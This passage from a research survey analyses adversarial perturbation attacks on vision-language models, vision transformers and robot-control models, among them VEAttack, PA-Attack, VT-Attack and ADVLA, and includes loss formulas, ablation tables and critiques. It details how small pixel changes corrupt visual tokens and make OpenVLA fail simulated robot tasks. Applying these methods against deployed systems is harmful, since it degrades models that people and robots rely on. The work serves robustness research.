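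VT-Attack was stronger than VEAttack on VQAv2 at this budget, reducing the accuracy of the two LLaVA models to about 21%, compared with about 38% for VEAttack. *PA-Attack* (2026), from an overlapping team, reports the same ordering at 8/255 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 25.0% for VT-Attack and 36.3% for VEAttack. VEAttack was clearly stronger on both caption benchmarks.

The recomputed entry in the table corrects a copying error. The averages printed for AttackVLM-ii on POPE, 49.3 at 2/255 and 45.0 at 4/255, repeat its VQAv2 row. Its scores on the three models average 62.0 and 55.8. The printed numbers would wrongly rank AttackVLM-ii as a stronger attack than VEAttack, which scored 51.9 and 49.0. On OpenFlamingo, however, AttackVLM-ii did reduce the POPE score further at 4/255, to 48.1 compared with 59.6 for VEAttack.

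POPE is also a poor measure of what the attack did. It consists of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the image, and "yes" is correct for half of them. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of present objects that the model finds. A model that always answered "yes" would score 66.7 regardless of the image, and one that guessed at random would score about 50. VT-Attack's 66.4 on LLaVA-1.5-13B could therefore come from answers that don't depend on the image at all. Mei and colleagues interpret VEAttack's low scores as a sign of increased hallucination, but a score in the 40s can also mean that the model answered "no" too often and missed objects that were there.

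To explain why captions suffered more than answers, Mei and colleagues examined the language model's attention. Average attention from output tokens to image tokens was 0.10 for captions and 0.08 for VQAv2, while attention to the instruction was 0.35 and 0.47, respectively. This fits their suggestion that question answering depends less on the image, but the difference in image attention is small. Guessing probably matters too, since a model can sometimes answer a short question correctly without useful visual information but can hardly guess a caption.

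After the attack, the captions often kept an ordinary sentence structure but described the wrong things. On COCO, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on SPICE, which compares the objects and relations in captions, fell by 87.1%. Its score on ROUGE-L, which counts words that appear in the same order as in the reference captions, fell by only 45.8%. In Mei and colleagues' examples, the new captions mentioned a bear, food or a game controller unrelated to the picture.

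VEAttack also worked on models with other encoders and connectors, at a budget of 8/255. It reduced COCO captioning scores from 94.0 to 10.0 on MiniGPT-4, whose visual part comes from BLIP-2, and from 139.2 to 40.4 on mPLUG-Owl2. These figures come from Mei and colleagues' table; their text gives 13.7 and 65.1 for the same attacks. Either set of figures shows that the attack does not need a linear projector, though mPLUG-Owl2 kept much more of its performance than MiniGPT-4.

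### The effect of the target and the loss

In ablation experiments, Mei and colleagues changed one part of the attack at a time. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255:

| Tokens attacked | Loss | COCO (CIDEr) | VQAv2 (%) | POPE (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 115.5 | 74.5 | 84.5 |
| Class token | Cosine | 25.5 | 50.0 | 59.1 |
| Class and patch tokens | Cosine | 10.5 | 42.0 | 46.0 |
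| Patch tokens | Cosine | 7.1 | 38.4 | 42.8 |
| Patch tokens | Euclidean distance | 39.6 | 53.6 | 64.3 |
| Patch tokens | KL divergence | 34.3 | 33.2 | 60.5 |

With cosine similarity as the loss, attacking the patch tokens did the most damage. Adding the class token to the objective weakened the attack, probably because the same limited pixel changes then had to serve two goals. Attacking only the class token was still fairly effective, removing 78% of the COCO score compared with 94% for the patch tokens. The difference was larger at 2/255, where the scores were 43.6 for the class token and 10.8 for the patch tokens. These comparisons use equal pixel budgets, so they answer the practical question that Proposition 2 leaves open.

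The loss mattered at least as much as the target. Attacking the patch tokens with Euclidean distance left a COCO score of 39.6, which is worse for the attacker than the 25.5 from attacking the class token with cosine similarity. The loss hardly mattered for the class token, where a separate test with squared Euclidean distance gave 25.2. The patch tokens were therefore the better target for captions only when the attack used cosine similarity.

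Mei and colleagues suggest that a Euclidean loss concentrates the change in a few dimensions, to which the projector may not be very sensitive. They think cosine similarity changes the direction of the features as a whole. The result makes Proposition 1 a less convincing explanation of the attack, because the Euclidean loss directly maximises the size of the token change, which is the quantity in the bound. Either PGD achieved smaller changes with this loss, or larger changes did less harm. Measuring the token changes under both losses would show which happened.

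In Mei and colleagues' table, cosine similarity was the best loss on every benchmark and budget except VQAv2 at 4/255, where KL divergence reduced accuracy to 33.2%, compared with 38.4% for cosine similarity. Their text says cosine similarity was best in every case. VT-Attack, which can also use KL divergence, had its advantage on VQAv2 too. The best loss may depend on the task, which a grey-box attacker does not know in advance.

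Access to the language model added little to this kind of attack. When Mei and colleagues added all of the language model's hidden states to the objective, the COCO score at 4/255 rose from 7.1 to 7.3 and the Flickr30k score fell from 6.3 to 5.4. Each run took more than three hours, up from about 50 minutes. This extended attack did not use the correct captions. A white-box attack that did use them reached 3.1 on COCO and 1.2 on Flickr30k, so full access does help an attacker who knows the task.

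### Fewer steps and larger budgets

VEAttack needs far fewer than 100 steps. It reduced performance by 84.4% with 10 steps and came close to its 100-step result with 50. This is understandable because eight steps of 1/255 can move a pixel value across the whole permitted range, from 4/255 below its original value to 4/255 above it, and later steps only refine the combination of pixel values.

Larger budgets also brought little improvement. *PA-Attack* reports that VEAttack at 8/255 reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B to a CIDEr score of 5.3 on COCO and 36.3% accuracy on VQAv2, compared with 7.1 and 38.4% at 4/255. Mei and colleagues found that the damage levelled off at about 8/255, and attribute this to a gap between the encoder's output and the projected features. A simpler explanation for captions is that a CIDEr score of 5 is already close to the minimum of zero. That does not explain VQAv2, where VT-Attack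 lowered accuracy to 25.0% at the same budget.

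## Choosing which tokens to disturb and where to push them

VEAttack weights every patch token equally and rewards any change of direction away from the clean values. Other grey-box attacks try to make better use of the same pixel budget by concentrating on certain tokens or pushing the tokens towards a specific target.

### Two weaknesses of treating all tokens alike

*PA-Attack*, presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, identifies two weaknesses in uniform objectives. One is that a few tokens can dominate the optimisation. The objective is an average, so it does not show how the changes are distributed across tokens. With 256 patch tokens, an average similarity of 0.44 could mean that every token has a similarity of 0.44, or that 144 tokens have fallen to 0 while the other 112 have not changed.

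Heat maps in *PA-Attack* show that the changes made by a uniform attack stay concentrated on the same few token positions throughout the run. (The maps show changes in token features according to the text, but changes in attention according to the caption, so it is unclear which was measured.) *PA-Attack* argues that uniform attacks damage only part of what the model perceives. In one example, after the class-token attack AttackVLM-ii altered a street scene, the model still described a man walking and correctly answered that someone was crossing the street.

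The other weakness is that many tokens are redundant. When the team masked a growing share of the visual tokens, the model kept much of its function with half of them gone. It did better when the remaining tokens were those with high attention than when they were chosen at random. A uniform attack may therefore use part of its budget on tokens that hardly matter.

However, redundancy is also a reason to spread the damage, because a model that can work with half its tokens may still work after an attack that ruins only some of them. PA-Attack uses prototypes to spread the changes and attention weights to focus them.

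### Prototypes as a destination

Similarity to the clean token measures how far a token has turned, but not in which direction. A token with 1,024 values has 1,023 independent directions at right angles to it, and turning by the same angle towards any of them lowers the similarity equally. PA-Attack also pushes the token towards a target that the attacker prepares in advance.

The team ran 3,000 random COCO photographs, none of them in the test set, through the encoder, which turned each one into a grid of tokens containing 262,144 numbers. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most between images, reduced each grid to 1,024 numbers. K-means clustering then used these smaller sets of numbers to sort the photographs into 20 groups of similar images.

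For each group, the team averaged the original grids position by position to get a prototype. A prototype has 256 tokens, as an image does, but it blends about 150 photographs on average, so it does not represent any particular scene.

To attack an image, the attacker picks the prototype with the lowest cosine similarity to it and maximises

(1/N) Σⱼ [−cos(zⱼ, z̃ⱼ) + λ · cos(z̃ⱼ, pⱼ)]

N is the number of tokens, zⱼ and z̃ⱼ are the clean and attacked tokens at position j, and pⱼ is the prototype's token at that position. The first term pushes each token away from its clean value, as VEAttack does, and the second pulls it towards the prototype. The team set the balance λ to 1, which worked slightly better than 0.5 or 2.

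With λ = 1, the best direction for a token is the prototype's token minus the clean one, after scaling both to length 1. If the two tokens are at right angles, the ideal attacked token has a similarity of 0.71 to the prototype and −0.71 to its clean value. The pixel budget will usually keep the attack well short of these values, but the second term still determines which way the token turns.

The team ran the full attack on LLaVA-1.5-7B with several destinations and measured the damage as the score reduction rate, which is one minus the ratio of the attacked score to the clean score. Averaged over COCO, Flickr30k and VQAv2, the rate was 82.9% with the farthest prototype, 81.6% with the nearest and 81.8% with a "mean sample", apparently the average of the guidance images. The farthest single photograph gave 80.6%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a generic destination,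 and little from choosing the farthest one.

The nearest single photograph was a bad choice, with a rate of 61.4%. Its tokens resemble the clean ones, so the second term pulls the attacked tokens back towards their clean values while the first term pushes them away.

The attacker does not need photographs like the victim's to make prototypes. *PA-Attack* reports average reductions on COCO, Flickr30k and TextVQA of 91.1% with prototypes made from scanned documents and 92.0% with prototypes made from science diagrams, compared with 92.8% with prototypes made from COCO.

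The settings used to build the prototypes mattered more. In tests of prototypes without attention weights, keeping 2,048 numbers per image after PCA instead of 1,024 lowered the average reduction from 74.4% to 70.7%. That is slightly below the 71.0% the attack achieved without prototypes, although the paper says every setting beat this baseline. The prototypes average the original grids, so PCA affects only the grouping, and a different grouping was enough to cancel the gain. The team also chose its settings based on results from benchmarks used in the main comparison, which may make that comparison somewhat optimistic.

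### Weighting tokens by attention

PA-Attack focuses on the tokens to which the encoder's class token attends most. The attacker takes the class token's attention weight on each patch in a middle layer and averages it over the heads. If aⱼ is this average for patch j, the patch's weight in the objective is

wⱼ = exp(20aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(20aₖ)

The factor of 20 controls how strongly the attack favours high-attention tokens. Compared with a patch at the uniform attention level of about 0.004, one with an attention weight of 0.05 counts about 2.5 times as much, and one with 0.30 about 370 times as much. Without the factor, the patch at 0.05 would count only 1.05 times as much. In the team's tests, values around 20 worked best on COCO and TextVQA, and a middle layer worked better than the last one.

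The attacker multiplies each token's term in the objective by its weight. The printed formula for the weighted objective has an extra minus sign at the front. Since the printed update rule increases the objective, following both literally would pull the tokens back towards their clean values and away from the prototype, the opposite of what the unweighted formula does. The attack did severe damage in the experiments, so the sign is probably a printing error. The paper links to public code, where this could be checked.

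The class token's attention also shifts as the image changes, often towards the background or distracting objects, according to the team. The attacker therefore recomputes the weights from the partly attacked image after 50 steps, then runs another 100 steps with the new weights. Recomputing more often helped only slightly.

In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly found that perturbing high-attention regions moves attention predictably to the next most salient regions. Their black-box, targeted attack, SAGA, uses one fixed attention map from an open model and perturbs the strongest regions first, then the next ones. This order accounts for the shift in advance, whereas PA-Attack measures the shift on the victim's encoder.

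### What each component adds

At a budget of 4/255, PA-Attack's reduction rate over five benchmarks was 79.0% on LLaVA-1.5-7B, 79.8% on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 66.4% on OpenFlamingo-9B. The mean was 75.1%, which *PA-Attack* gives as its main result, compared with 68.4% for VEAttack. The gap was larger at 2/255, where PA-Attack reached 72.6% and VEAttack 61.5%.

This comparison favours PA-Attack because it ran for 150 steps, while VEAttack ran for 100. The team's ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255 includes a fairer comparison. The table gives score reduction rates in per cent, with averages across the four benchmarks.

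| Components | Steps | COCO | Flickr30k | TextVQA | VQAv2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attack | 100 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 72.8 | 48.4 | 76.7 |
| Prototypes | 100 | 95.5 | 94.8 | 76.3 | 52.2 | 79.7 |
| Attention weights | 100 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 77.4 |
| Prototypes and attention weights | 100 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 76.6 | 54.2 | 80.2 |
| Uniform attack | 150 | 94.8 | 93.7 | 77.9 | 48.8 | 78.8 |
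| Prototypes and attention weights | 150 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 81.1 | 54.4 | 81.8 |
| Both, with weights recomputed midway | 150 | 96.5 | 95.7 | 86.3 | 56.4 | 83.7 |

The full method beat the 100-step uniform attack by 7.0 points on average, but running the uniform attack for 50 more steps closed 2.1 points of that gap. On TextVQA, the extra steps helped more than prototypes did.

Prototypes were the most useful single component at 100 steps, improving the result on every benchmark. Attention weights alone helped on VQAv2 and slightly on Flickr30k, but made the reductions on COCO and TextVQA marginally smaller. Adding them to an attack that already used prototypes helped noticeably only on VQAv2. Spreading the damage therefore helped the attack more than focusing it, as one might expect if the model can draw on redundant tokens.

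Recomputing the weights raised the reduction rate by 1.9 points on average, mostly because of TextVQA, where it rose from 81.1% to 86.3%. The model's clean accuracy on that dataset is only 37.1%, so the rise corresponds to a fall in accuracy of about 1.9 points, or roughly 10 more wrong answers among 500 questions.

In the heat maps from *PA-Attack*, prototypes spread the changes over many more tokens, and attention weights added stronger changes to a few important ones. The paper acknowledges that spreading the changes may weaken the focus on the most critical tokens.

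PA-Attack did less damage to newer models, even at 8/255 and with 300 steps. Over four tests on Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B, it reduced scores by an average of 38.0%, compared with 33.4% for VEAttack. This average is not comparable with the earlier 75.1%, because these tests left out captioning, where attacks usually do the most damage. But both sets of tests included POPE, where PA-Attack reduced InternVL2's score by 27%, from 88.6 to 64.8, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's by 60% with half the pixel budget. VEAttack lowered InternVL2's POPE score slightly further, to 63.8.

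Some questions also remain easy to answer with damaged tokens. In one failed attack, the model was asked what colour the zebras in the image were and correctly answered black and white. The language model can give that answer from its general knowledge of zebras.

### VT-Attack's three targets

VT-Attack, a grey-box attack from *Break the Visual Perception*, treats all tokens as equally important and attacks them in three ways at once by maximising the sum of three losses.

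The feature loss measures how far each patch token has moved from its clean value, using KL divergence or mean squared error.

The relation loss is meant to break up groups of similar tokens. Tokens from the same object or region tend to form clusters, partly because attention shares information between them. The attacker clusters the clean tokens with k-means and pushes each attacked token away from the centre of its original cluster. *Break the Visual Perception* warns that, under the feature loss alone, a token could move far from its clean value and still end up near that centre.

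This second loss is closer to the first than its name implies. If c is the centre of a token's cluster and the loss is squared distance,

‖z̃ − c‖² = ‖z̃ − z‖² + 2⟨z̃ − z, z − c⟩ + ‖z − c‖²

The first term on the right is the feature loss, and the last is constant during the attack. The middle term rewards movement outwards from the centre. The formula does not compare the attacked tokens with each other, so an entire cluster could move together, keeping its internal distances unchanged, and still produce a high loss.

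The semantics loss uses the class token to lower the similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and a caption, so the attacker also needs a caption and CLIP's text encoder. That is a modest extra requirement for a public CLIP model, but the team could not apply this loss to mPLUG-Owl2, whose image encoder had been trained further and had no matching text encoder.

The team tested the losses separately and in combination on Otter, an open vision-language model, at 8/255 with 1,000 steps. It used ten prompts for each of three kinds of task and checked by hand whether the answers had become wrong. The average success rate was 61% for the semantics loss, 79% each for the feature and relation losses, 81% for those two together and 82% for all three. The feature and relation results are unsurprisingly similar, given how much their formulas share.

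A white-box attack through the whole model succeeded on 81% of captions but only 14% of general questions, while the full VT-Attack succeeded on 91% and 72%, respectively. This supports attacking the encoder when the attacker does not know what users will ask.

The semantics loss may still help with crowded scenes. The feature and relation losses were less effective on images with more separate segments, but the semantics loss was not.

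Comparisons of VT-Attack with other attacks depend heavily on how many steps it runs. Mei and colleagues ran it for 1,000 steps, while *PA-Attack* ran it for 150. The table combines both sets of scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and lower scores mean more damage. Without an attack, the model scores 115.5 on COCO and 74.5% on VQAv2.

| Attack | Steps | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
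|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VT-Attack | 150 | 66.8 | 29.5 | 60.1 | 28.3 |
| VT-Attack | 1,000 | 50.8 | 12.2 | 53.6 | 21.4 |
| VEAttack | 100 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 |
| PA-Attack | 150 | 6.1 | 4.1 | 33.9 | 32.5 |

At a perturbation budget of 4/255, running VT-Attack for 1,000 steps instead of 150 cut the COCO score from 29.5 to 12.2, so the 150-step result understates the attack's strength. The longer run is slow, though, and Mei and colleagues found that a 50-step VEAttack took about one-thirteenth of the time.

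VT-Attack beat PA-Attack on VQAv2 at 4/255 even with 150 steps, and also beat it on LLaVA-1.5-13B, by 27.6% to 34.4%. It had no such advantage on OpenFlamingo or at 2/255, where PA-Attack was far stronger. At 8/255 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, VT-Attack again led on VQAv2, by 25.0% to 31.9%, but PA-Attack did more damage on COCO, Flickr30k and TextVQA.

No experiment isolates why VT-Attack is strong on VQAv2. Its loss function is a plausible reason, because KL divergence also beat cosine similarity on VQAv2 at 4/255 when VEAttack used it on the patch tokens. For general questions, an attacker might therefore gain more by changing the loss than by choosing tokens more carefully.

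### Sparse changes against a robot-control model

In ADVLA, Zhang and colleagues use attention to limit which pixels change. The attack targets OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm. OpenVLA's projector receives the combined tokens of two ViT encoders. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the projector's clean and attacked output tokens, because the projector is the last component the attacker can see.

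The attention map comes from one of the two encoders and mostly highlights the robot arm. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of using it:

- Attention-weighted gradient: multiply each pixel's gradient by the attention on its patch.
- Masked gradient: change only the pixels in the patches with the most attention.
- Masked loss: change any pixel, but count only the tokens of the patches with the most attention.

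Only masking the gradient makes the perturbation sparse. If the mask keeps the top 10% of a 16 by 16 grid, the attack can change about 25 patches. Pixels in these patches can still disturb tokens elsewhere in the image through attention. Masking the loss instead lets pixels anywhere in the image help disturb the selected tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times. A run counted as a failure if the robot did not finish the task in time. The failure rate was 23.5% without an attack and about 25% with random noise at 4/255. The table gives average failure rates under attack.

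| Attack | 2/255, 2 steps | 4/255, 4 steps | 4/255, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pixels and tokens | 39.2% | 90.7% | 100% |
| Attention-weighted gradient | 47.4% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Masked gradient | 39.1% | 91.4% | 100% |
| Masked loss | 38.2% | 87.5% | 99.6% |

At 4/255, the masked gradient made every task fail in six steps, as did the attack on the whole image. The results at 2/255 are much weaker, but the attack used only two steps at that budget, so the table does not separate the effects of the smaller budget and the shorter search.

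The printed procedure leaves it unclear whether the changes were confined to the selected patches. It first adds random noise to the whole image and masks only the later updates, so small changes remain in every patch unless the code also masks the starting noise. The code may well do so, since Zhang and colleagues' pictures show noise only in the selected patches. Either way, the starting noise is unlikely to explain the failures, because random noise alone had so little effect.

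The attention-weighted gradient has a more serious discrepancy. The printed update uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying by a positive weight does not change that sign, so the weights should have almost no effect. Yet the failure rate at 2/255 was 8 points higher with them, a large difference over about 2,000 trials. The experiments probably applied the weights in some other way. PA-Attack avoids the problem by weighting the tokens' terms before computing the gradient. Each pixel's gradient adds up contributions from many tokens, so changing their relative weights can change the sign of the sum.

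ADVLA shows that an attacker can stop a simulated robot from completing its tasks by changing a small part of the image, without access to the component that chooses the robot's movements. The evidence for using attention to pick that part is weaker, because Zhang and colleagues did not compare their mask with a random one of the same size or with one covering the patches that receive the least attention. The high failure rates may therefore be due more to OpenVLA's sensitivity to small changes than to the choice of patches.

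## How a changed token draws or diverts attention

PA-Attack and ADVLA use attention weights to choose which tokens or pixels to disturb. Other attacks target attention itself by changing pixels so that tokens take in more from one patch, or less from the patches that matter. Most of this work assumed full access to a classifier or an object detector, but some of the objectives need only an encoder.

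### From a changed key to a larger share

When changed pixels alter a token, they also alter its key, from k to k + Δk. Its score with another token's query q then changes by

q · Δk / √d

In ViT-Large, each head uses vectors of 64 numbers, so √d is 8. Raising a score by 5 therefore requires raising the dot product by 40.

The softmax turns differences between scores into ratios between weights. Suppose that a query has the same score with all 256 patch tokens (leaving the class token aside), so each token has a weight of 1/256, or 0.4%. If the attack raises one score by s, that token's weight becomes

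e^s / (e^s + 255)

A rise of 5 in its score gives the token 36.8% of the attention and cuts every other token's share from 0.4% to 0.25%. A rise of 8 gives it 92.1% and cuts the others to 0.03%. Real scores are rarely equal, and the gain is smaller when other tokens already have high scores. If another patch already scored 5 above the rest, a rise of 5 would give the attacked token only 26.9%.

A single key has a score with every query, so the attacker wants one Δk that raises all of its scores. Each query is the average query plus a remainder, q = q̄ + r. Changing the key by Δk changes each score by q̄ · Δk/√d, which is the same for all queries, plus r · Δk/√d, which averages to zero across queries. If the queries are scattered around zero, q̄ is small, and the scores rise for some queries about as much as they fall for others. If the queries form a tight cluster away from zero, moving the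 key towards the cluster raises nearly all the scores.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) argued in *Give Me Your Attention* that trained vision transformers usually fit the second description. The models' normalisation layers shift tokens away from zero, which separates queries and keys into distinct clusters. Training also produces query and key matrices that strongly amplify some directions. In the first layer of a trained ViT-B, the largest singular value of the product of these two matrices was 61, compared with 0.8 before training.

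### Why a larger share is not damage in itself

Attention weights only determine how much of each value vector a token receives. In the equal-score example, let a and a′ be the attacked token's weight before and after the attack, v its clean value, Δv the change in that value, and m the average value of the other tokens. The attack changes the query's update by

(a′ − a)(v − m) + a′ · Δv

The first term is the effect of shifting attention towards the token's original content. It is zero if that content equals the average of the rest, however much attention the token gains. The second term is the effect of corrupting the content. If the attack changes the value but leaves the weight at 0.4%, Δv has very little effect on the output. At a weight of 36.8%, the same Δv has 94 times the effect.

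An attacker can also use this relationship to suppress a region. *VIP* (2025) is a method for hiding parts of an image from vision-language models. Its objective has one term that lowers the attention weights on the chosen tokens and another that shrinks their value vectors.

### Moving one key towards the queries

Ordinary gradient attacks tend not to exploit the attention weights. The derivative of a weight a with respect to its own score is a(1 − a), which is 0.23 at a weight of 36.8% but only 0.004 at 0.4%. For a token that starts with little attention, the gradient through its score is therefore small, even when a higher score would help the attack. Lovisotto and colleagues compared the gradient through the weights with the gradient through the values in six ViTs. The median ratio was 3% to 8% in the first eight layers and rose to between 10% and 47% in the twelfth.

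The Attention-Fool attack raises attention scores before the softmax, where the derivative does not vanish. For each head, the objective is the average score between all queries and the attacked token's key. Another version counts only the class token's query. The attack combines these objectives across heads and layers with a smooth maximum, which lets it concentrate on the heads and layers that respond most, and adds the result to the classification loss.

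The team had white-box access and placed a 16-by-16-pixel adversarial patch in the top left corner, covering exactly one of the ViT's patches. They ran 250 PGD steps on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows accuracy in per cent for PGD with momentum, which averages gradients over several steps. The attention term is the one for the class token.

| Model and image size | Clean | Classification loss | With attention term |
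|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

DeiT is a ViT trained with heavy data augmentation instead of pretraining on a larger dataset. The attention term helped much less on DeiT-B than on ViT-B, and momentum mattered more. Without either, the attack left DeiT-B at 224 pixels with 36.0% accuracy. Adding only the attention term lowered this to 33.7%, while adding only momentum lowered it to 16.8%. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong class, the attention term raised the success rate on ViT-B only slightly, from 42.7% to 43.6%.

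The results on DETR, an object detector, are more relevant to grey-box attacks. DETR runs a convolutional network over the image and passes the resulting grid of feature vectors to a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked one token in the first transformer layer with a 64-by-64-pixel patch that covered less than 0.64% of the image. They measured mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for correctly placed and labelled boxes, and ignored boxes that mostly overlapped the patch.

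| DETR version | Clean | Classification loss | Attention loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 53.0 | 34.9 | 29.5 | 21.0 |
| ResNet-50, finer grid | 54.3 | 17.7 | 15.0 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.4 | 31.8 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-101, finer grid | 56.7 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |

The attention loss alone did more damage than the classification loss on all four detectors, although it used neither a label nor the detector's output. With a smaller patch of 48 by 48 pixels, the attention loss kept a clear advantage only on the two ResNet-101 versions. The test set had just 100 images, so small differences mean little.

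*Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented a similar white-box attack at about the same time. Its objective combines the classification loss with the attention weights that all tokens place on the attacked patch, summed over all heads and layers. It uses weights computed after the softmax, so the attention term has the weak gradients that Attention-Fool avoids.

The two parts of the objective also conflicted. On DeiT-Base with one attacked patch, using the classification loss alone reduced accuracy to 22.1%. Adding the attention term made the attack much weaker, with accuracy at 63.5%. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of the attention gradient that opposed the classification gradient, accuracy fell to 19.0%, slightly lower than with the classification loss alone.

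### Attention that points at places

Some newer detectors use deformable attention, which has no scores between queries and keys. Each token uses its own features to predict a few places to read from, often four, and a weight for each. Changing one key can't draw attention from every token, because most tokens never read from that key's location.

Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) used white-box access to attack these pointers instead, in *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*. Their objective minimises the squared distance between where tokens point and a location the attacker chooses, and raises the scores behind the corresponding weights. In the collaborative version, a source patch redirects the pointers to a target patch elsewhere in the image, which the attacker optimises to increase the detector's error.

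On Deformable DETR, this attack reduced average precision on COCO to 0% with patches covering less than 1% of the image. On a detector that combines seven camera views, patches covering 0.1% of the total area also reduced the accuracy score to 0%. Alam and colleagues evaluated the attack on only 40 frames from each dataset. Attacking the pointers without the detector's loss also worked, but needed larger patches.

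An attacker can also divert attention without giving it a new destination. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, used no adversarial patch, and changed the whole image within a budget of 8/255 over 10 PGD steps. Their white-box attack first runs the detector on the clean image and selects the tokens inside the detected boxes. It then pushes those tokens' attention scores in the last encoder layer towards a false pattern. The team tried four patterns:

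- equal attention to every token
- the original ranking in reverse
- the original scores in random order
- most attention on the token that originally had the least

On the 5,000 COCO validation images, the attack reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1 to 0.97. All four patterns left DETR's mAP below 3. On DINO, a detector with deformable attention, the attack reduced mAP from 56.8 to 1.44, while the strongest earlier attack reduced it to 7.3.

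Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself and does not depend on how the attack disrupts it. But the damage could instead come from changes to the features from which DETR's attention layer computes both its scores and its values. The attack can alter the scores only by altering these features, and four very different attention patterns could be equally destructive because all of them require large changes to the features.

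### Adversarial patches and natural corruptions

Attention might amplify the effect of a bad patch or suppress it. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) tested both possibilities in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* by comparing DeiT models with ResNets, a common family of convolutional networks. They paired models of similar size and clean accuracy and trained each pair with the same recipe. The shared recipe matters because training techniques alone changed a ResNet's vulnerability considerably.

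The natural corruptions were 15 types of damage, such as noise, applied to randomly chosen patches at the highest severity. The adversarial patches were optimized with white-box access for 10,000 steps on the classification loss, and their pixels could take any value. Each image has 196 patches. The table gives the percentage of originally correct images that each model got wrong after the patches were changed.

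| Model | 32 corrupted | 96 corrupted | 196 corrupted | 1 adversarial | 2 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 |

DeiT was more robust to natural corruption but much more vulnerable to adversarial patches. One adversarial patch fooled DeiT-small more often than severe corruption of the entire image did. In the attention rollout maps Gu and colleagues show, DeiT attends less to naturally corrupted patches and more to adversarial ones.

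The ranking is less certain for small pixel changes. With one patch and a budget of about 8/255, Gu and colleagues fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet18 on 2.9%. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu and colleagues found the reverse at 8/255, with DeiT-tiny keeping 57.6% accuracy and ResNet18 45.3%. Fu and colleagues used published models trained with different recipes, which may explain the disagreement. Both teams found that DeiT is more vulnerable than ResNet when the pixels in the patch can take any value.

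### Whether captured attention causes the error

Attention often moves towards an adversarial patch when an attack succeeds. *DRIFT* (2026) measured this shift in π₀, a robot policy. Of the attention from the word "bowl" in the instruction to one camera's image, 28% to 33% went to the patch's region, compared with 1.7% in the clean image. The shift occurred alongside the robot's failure, but the patch might have caused that failure in some other way.

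Gu and colleagues' measurements also leave room for other causes. They computed how sensitive the correct class's score was to each pixel. An adversarial patch covering 0.5% of the image accounted for on average 2.0% of the total sensitivity on DeiT-small and 0.4% on ResNet50. The most sensitive pixel lay inside the patch in only 8.3% of DeiT-small cases, although the attack succeeded on 61.5% of images. These gradients are not attention weights, but they give little support to the idea that the patch captures nearly all the attention.

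Interventions provide better evidence. Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores by a temperature above 1 before the softmax, which evens out the weights. In the equal-score example, a temperature of 2 would reduce a lead of 5 to 2.5 and the token's share from 36.8% to 4.6%. The smoothing made DeiT more robust and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. They also found that Mixer, which splits images into patches but has no attention, was about as robust as a ResNet, with a fooling rate of 31.4%. Both results suggest that attention contributes to the vulnerability. Neither isolates the effect of the weights the attack changes, since smoothing alters every attention weight and Mixer differs from DeiT in other ways.

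After attacking DETR, Lovisotto and colleagues replaced the attacked token at the transformer's input with its version from the clean image and left the other tokens unchanged. With the attention loss and the 64-pixel patch, mAP recovered to between 50.7 and 57.1, close to the clean scores. With the classification loss, the replacement hardly changed mAP on three of the four detectors and raised it by only about 4 points on the other. Attention-Fool thus does nearly all its damage through the one token it targets. But the replacement restored the token's key and value together, so the test cannot separate the effect of captured attention from that of corrupted content.

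Raising a token's attention scores can even hinder an attack. The conflict between losses in *Patch-Fool* is one example. In another, Lovisotto and colleagues found that their attack nearly failed unless they first scaled the queries and keys in each head to an average length of 1. Without this scaling, ViT-B kept at least 80% accuracy, compared with 3.1% under the classification loss alone. The attack probably focused on heads with large scores, whether or not those heads affected the answer. Accuracy also depended on the layer, falling to 0.0% when the attention term targeted ViT-B's first layer but only to 39.1% when it targeted the second.

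The test that comes closest to separating weights from values is in TAPDreamer, the attack on robot models that optimises an adversarial patch on a public encoder. Write A for the clean attention weights, V for the clean values and Δ for the change in each. Leaving out the residual connection and a final matrix, Lu and colleagues split the change in the attention layer's output into

A · ΔV + ΔA · V + ΔA · ΔV

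The three terms come from changed values, changed weights, and both changing together. The joint term was the largest for the optimised patch but small for a random patch. This result agrees with the equal-score example, where a changed value has little effect until the token's weight rises.

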